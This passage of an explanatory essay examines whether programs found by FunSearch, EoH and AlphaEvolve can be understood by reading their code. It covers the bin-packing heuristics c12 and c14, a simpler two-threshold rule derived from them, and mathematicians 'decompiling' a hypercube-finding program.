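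The scores between 0.9 and 0.98 look like finely tuned preferences. In fact, none of them can ever win, because an empty bin is always available and scores 0.99. Ten lines of the program can therefore go without changing a single decision. In Python, with "left" for the space left over, this shorter version does the same job:

```python
def score(left):
    if left <= 2: return 4
    if left <= 3: return 3
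    if left <= 5: return 2
    if left <= 7: return 1
    if left <= 21: return 0.98
    return 0.99
```

The line with 21 has to stay. Without it, a gap of 15 would also score 0.99, and the program might select it. The original has six conditions for gaps of 8 to 21 but needs only one of them, so a reader can't tell which lines matter by looking at each one separately.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that they removed unused lines and renamed some variables to make the published programs more readable. The ten lines probably survived because the program runs them, even though their results never affect the outcome. A reader who assumed these lines mattered could spend a long time trying to work out why a gap of 12 should score higher than a gap of 9.

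### A three-line formula that experts couldn't explain by reading

The other program, c14, is much shorter and much harder to understand. It is for packing items into bins that hold 100 units. The items average about 40 units, and only about 8 percent are smaller than 20. With 100,000 such items, c14 used 0.03 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while BestFit used 3.79 percent more.

The whole calculation takes three lines of code. If s is the size of the item, b the free space in a bin, and c the free space in an empty bin, the first line gives each bin the score:

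f = (b − c)² / s + b² / s² + b² / s³

For most items, this number is large when a bin is fairly full and small when it is nearly empty. The second line makes the score negative unless the item fits exactly. If the program stopped there, it would be simple to describe but would pack very badly. It would use a bin that the item fills exactly, and otherwise open a new one.

The third line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin's score now depends partly on its neighbour, although the order of the bins has nothing to do with how well an item fits. For an item of 40 and three bins with 60, 75 and 100 units free, the order alone can change the decision:

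| Free space, in list order | Scores after line 1 | Scores after line 2 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 75, 100 | 42.3, 19.2, 6.4 | −42.3, −19.2, −6.4 | −42.3, 23.1, 12.8 |
| 75, 60, 100 | 19.2, 42.3, 6.4 | −19.2, −42.3, −6.4 | −19.2, −23.1, 35.9 |

In the first case, the program puts the item in the bin with 75 units free. In the second, it puts the item in the empty bin, because the preceding bin happens to be the fullest of the three.

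Herrmann and Pallez say that at this line they could no longer interpret the program from its code alone. They could see that a bin scores well if it is nearly empty or its neighbour is fairly full, but not why scoring bins this way should use fewer of them. The effect depends on which bins end up next to each other, which depends on everything the program has already packed.

They therefore studied the program's behaviour. The formula suggested that c14 favoured roomy bins, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with WorstFit's choice. When both used an old bin, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an old one. To find out when, they measured how much space WorstFit would have left in those cases, which was mostly less than about 20 units.

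This gave them a rough description. If an item fits a bin exactly, c14 puts it there. Otherwise, c14 behaves like WorstFit if some bin would have more than 20 units left after taking the item, and opens a new bin if none would. Like c12, it avoids leaving gaps that few items can fill. But the number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and Herrmann and Pallez tried several experiments and report only the ones that worked. They conclude that they had to treat c14 as if they couldn't see its code.

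The formula did give them the idea of comparing c14 with WorstFit, but it is fair to say that they formed a first guess from the code and found the explanation through experiments.

Herrmann and Pallez also looked at a packing program from a later system, EoH, which evolves a description in words alongside each program. The program doesn't depend on neighbouring bins, and comments explain its parts, but they still found it largely hard to explain. One comment seems to be false. It describes a line as penalizing large bins, but the line adds 0.8 to the score of bins with a lot of room and only 0.3 to the others. Since the highest score wins, this favours the large bins.

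### A simpler rule with two thresholds

Once Herrmann and Pallez knew what the programs had in common, they could write it down as a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it in the bin where it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin that would still have at least b units left, using FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to choose among them.
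3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

For c12's items, the best values were a = 5 and b = 24. With these values and FirstFit in the second step, the rule used about 2.7 percent fewer bins than BestFit and 0.7 percent fewer than c12. For c14's items, the rule did best with a = 1, b = 21 and WorstFit in the second step. It used about 3.4 percent fewer bins than BestFit and 0.1 percent fewer than c14.

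The rule did slightly better than c12 and c14, but it matters more that two numbers were enough to match them. Herrmann and Pallez tried many thresholds and chose the best for each kind of item, which probably makes the rule look a little better than it is. Trying them took only minutes on a laptop, so someone with different items can easily do the same. By contrast, c14 did so badly on one other range of item sizes that its results didn't fit on the graph.

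Because people know why the rule works, they can predict when it won't. Suppose b is 24 and every item has size 1. The rule would stop filling each bin at 126 units, since one more item would leave only 23 units free. It would need about 19 percent more bins than necessary.

### What Romera-Paredes and colleagues learned by reading

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had found much the same principle by reading the packing programs. In the original FunSearch paper, they observe that several of the programs put an item in the fullest bin that can hold it only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that leaves more space. They explain that this avoids small gaps that nothing is likely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez checked this claim for c12 and made it more precise.

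So reading did reveal a usable rule. The program c12 explicitly contains both of its important thresholds, 7 and 21, although the useless lines between them make the rule harder to notice. Herrmann and Pallez play this down when they write that the generated programs don't explicitly contain the patterns they found, which is true of c14 but not of c12. Having several programs with the same strategy may also have helped the FunSearch team, because a reader can compare them to see what they share.

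The two groups also mean different things by "interpretable". Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare programs with lists of numbers. That comparison makes less sense for packing than for cap sets, because the alternative in packing is another rule, such as BestFit, that anyone can explain in a sentence. Herrmann and Pallez ask whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. They answer no for c14 and the EoH program, but find c12 relatively easy to interpret.

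Their verdict is based on the attempts of two people, who didn't record how long they took or test other readers. They also admit that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. On the other hand, they specialize in scheduling, a closely related field, so a typical programmer would be unlikely to do better.

Reading the code helped most clearly in the cap-set work. The capacity is a number that measures how fast the largest cap sets grow, and its exact value is unknown. The program in which the researchers noticed four groups of three positions raised the proven minimum for the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. After they restricted the search to solutions with that kind of symmetry, it raised the minimum to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after the researchers had read the code and understood part of it.

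### Following a program and explaining its success

Given an item and a list of bins, a patient reader with a calculator can work out every score c14 computes and always predict which bin it will choose. Most comprehension experiments test this ability, including the one on GenProg's patches.

Explaining why the program succeeds is a different task, because some of the reasons lie outside the program. Both packing programs do well because small items are rare and many more items are still to come. People set these conditions when they chose the test data, and the search kept whatever scored well on it. Neither condition appears in the code, so a reader who has only the program can't learn from it that a gap of 15 is useless.

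A person can also have an explanation of a program without being able to predict each step it takes. According to the rough description of c14, an item of 40 should go into a bin with 75 units free if that is the roomiest old bin. In the second case in the table, the program opens an empty bin instead. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that their description differs noticeably from what c14 does. The description is good enough for reusing the idea, but not for guaranteeing every decision the program makes.

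Researchers could test whether readers understand why a program works by asking them when it will fail. Someone who knows why c12 works can predict, without running it, that it will do worse than BestFit when there are only a few items, or when many of them are small enough to fill the gaps it avoids. Someone who can only trace the code would have to try these cases, and might not think of them. The same question might have exposed the flaw in GenProg's trimming patch by leading a reader to try a word with no spaces after it.

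Nobody intended c14 to avoid gaps of less than 20 units, yet people could discover that it does and why this helps. This explains what the program achieves as a whole, but not why the formula contains the term b² / s³, and there may be no reason for it.

### A mathematician's account of "decompiling" a program

An explanation can go further in mathematics, where people may be able to prove that a program's method always works. The mathematician Geordie Williamson described such a case in a public lecture in July 2026. The case began with a question about the possible orderings of n items (Williamson, 2026, *AI and humanity's long conversation*, lecture notes).

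Two orderings of n items count as connected if swapping two items turns one into the other. Some groups of orderings are connected in the same way as the corners of a hypercube, which generalizes the square and the cube to any number of dimensions. An easy way to find such a group is to divide the items into pairs and let each pair be swapped or not. With four items, this gives two independent choices, so the resulting orderings form a square. But 16 of the 24 orderings of four items form a four-dimensional hypercube. Williamson and colleagues wanted to know how large such hypercubes can get as n grows.

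The mathematicians scored each program by the average size of the hypercubes it produced for values of n from 10 to 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than they had expected. They then switched to AlphaEvolve, which overnight found a program that did much better and seemed to work for every n.

At this point, in Williamson's words, "we had a program that performs well but we didn't understand why". The mathematicians then needed several days to "decompile" it, which is Williamson's term for turning the Python code into something meaningful to people.

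In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) prove that when n is a power of 2, the pattern gives a hypercube whose dimension grows in proportion to n log n. This is the fastest growth possible, up to a constant factor. Using separate pairs gives a dimension of only n/2. They also prove that the hypercube's corners are exactly the orderings whose digits have a simple property, which researchers had already used in numerical integration and mathematical finance.

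The program's good scores covered only a limited range of n, while the proof covers every power of 2. The mathematicians can now describe the hypercube and know that the pattern continues without relying on the program. Their explanation is therefore more complete than the one for c14, which is based on simulations and describes the program's choices only approximately.

However, the conditions were unusually good, because the readers were experts who had chosen the question themselves and the program followed a regular pattern that matched a known idea. Ellenberg and colleagues call the situation unusual, and Williamson notes that AlphaEvolve does less well on many other problems. Even so, a team of mathematicians took several days to explain one program that the search had produced overnight.
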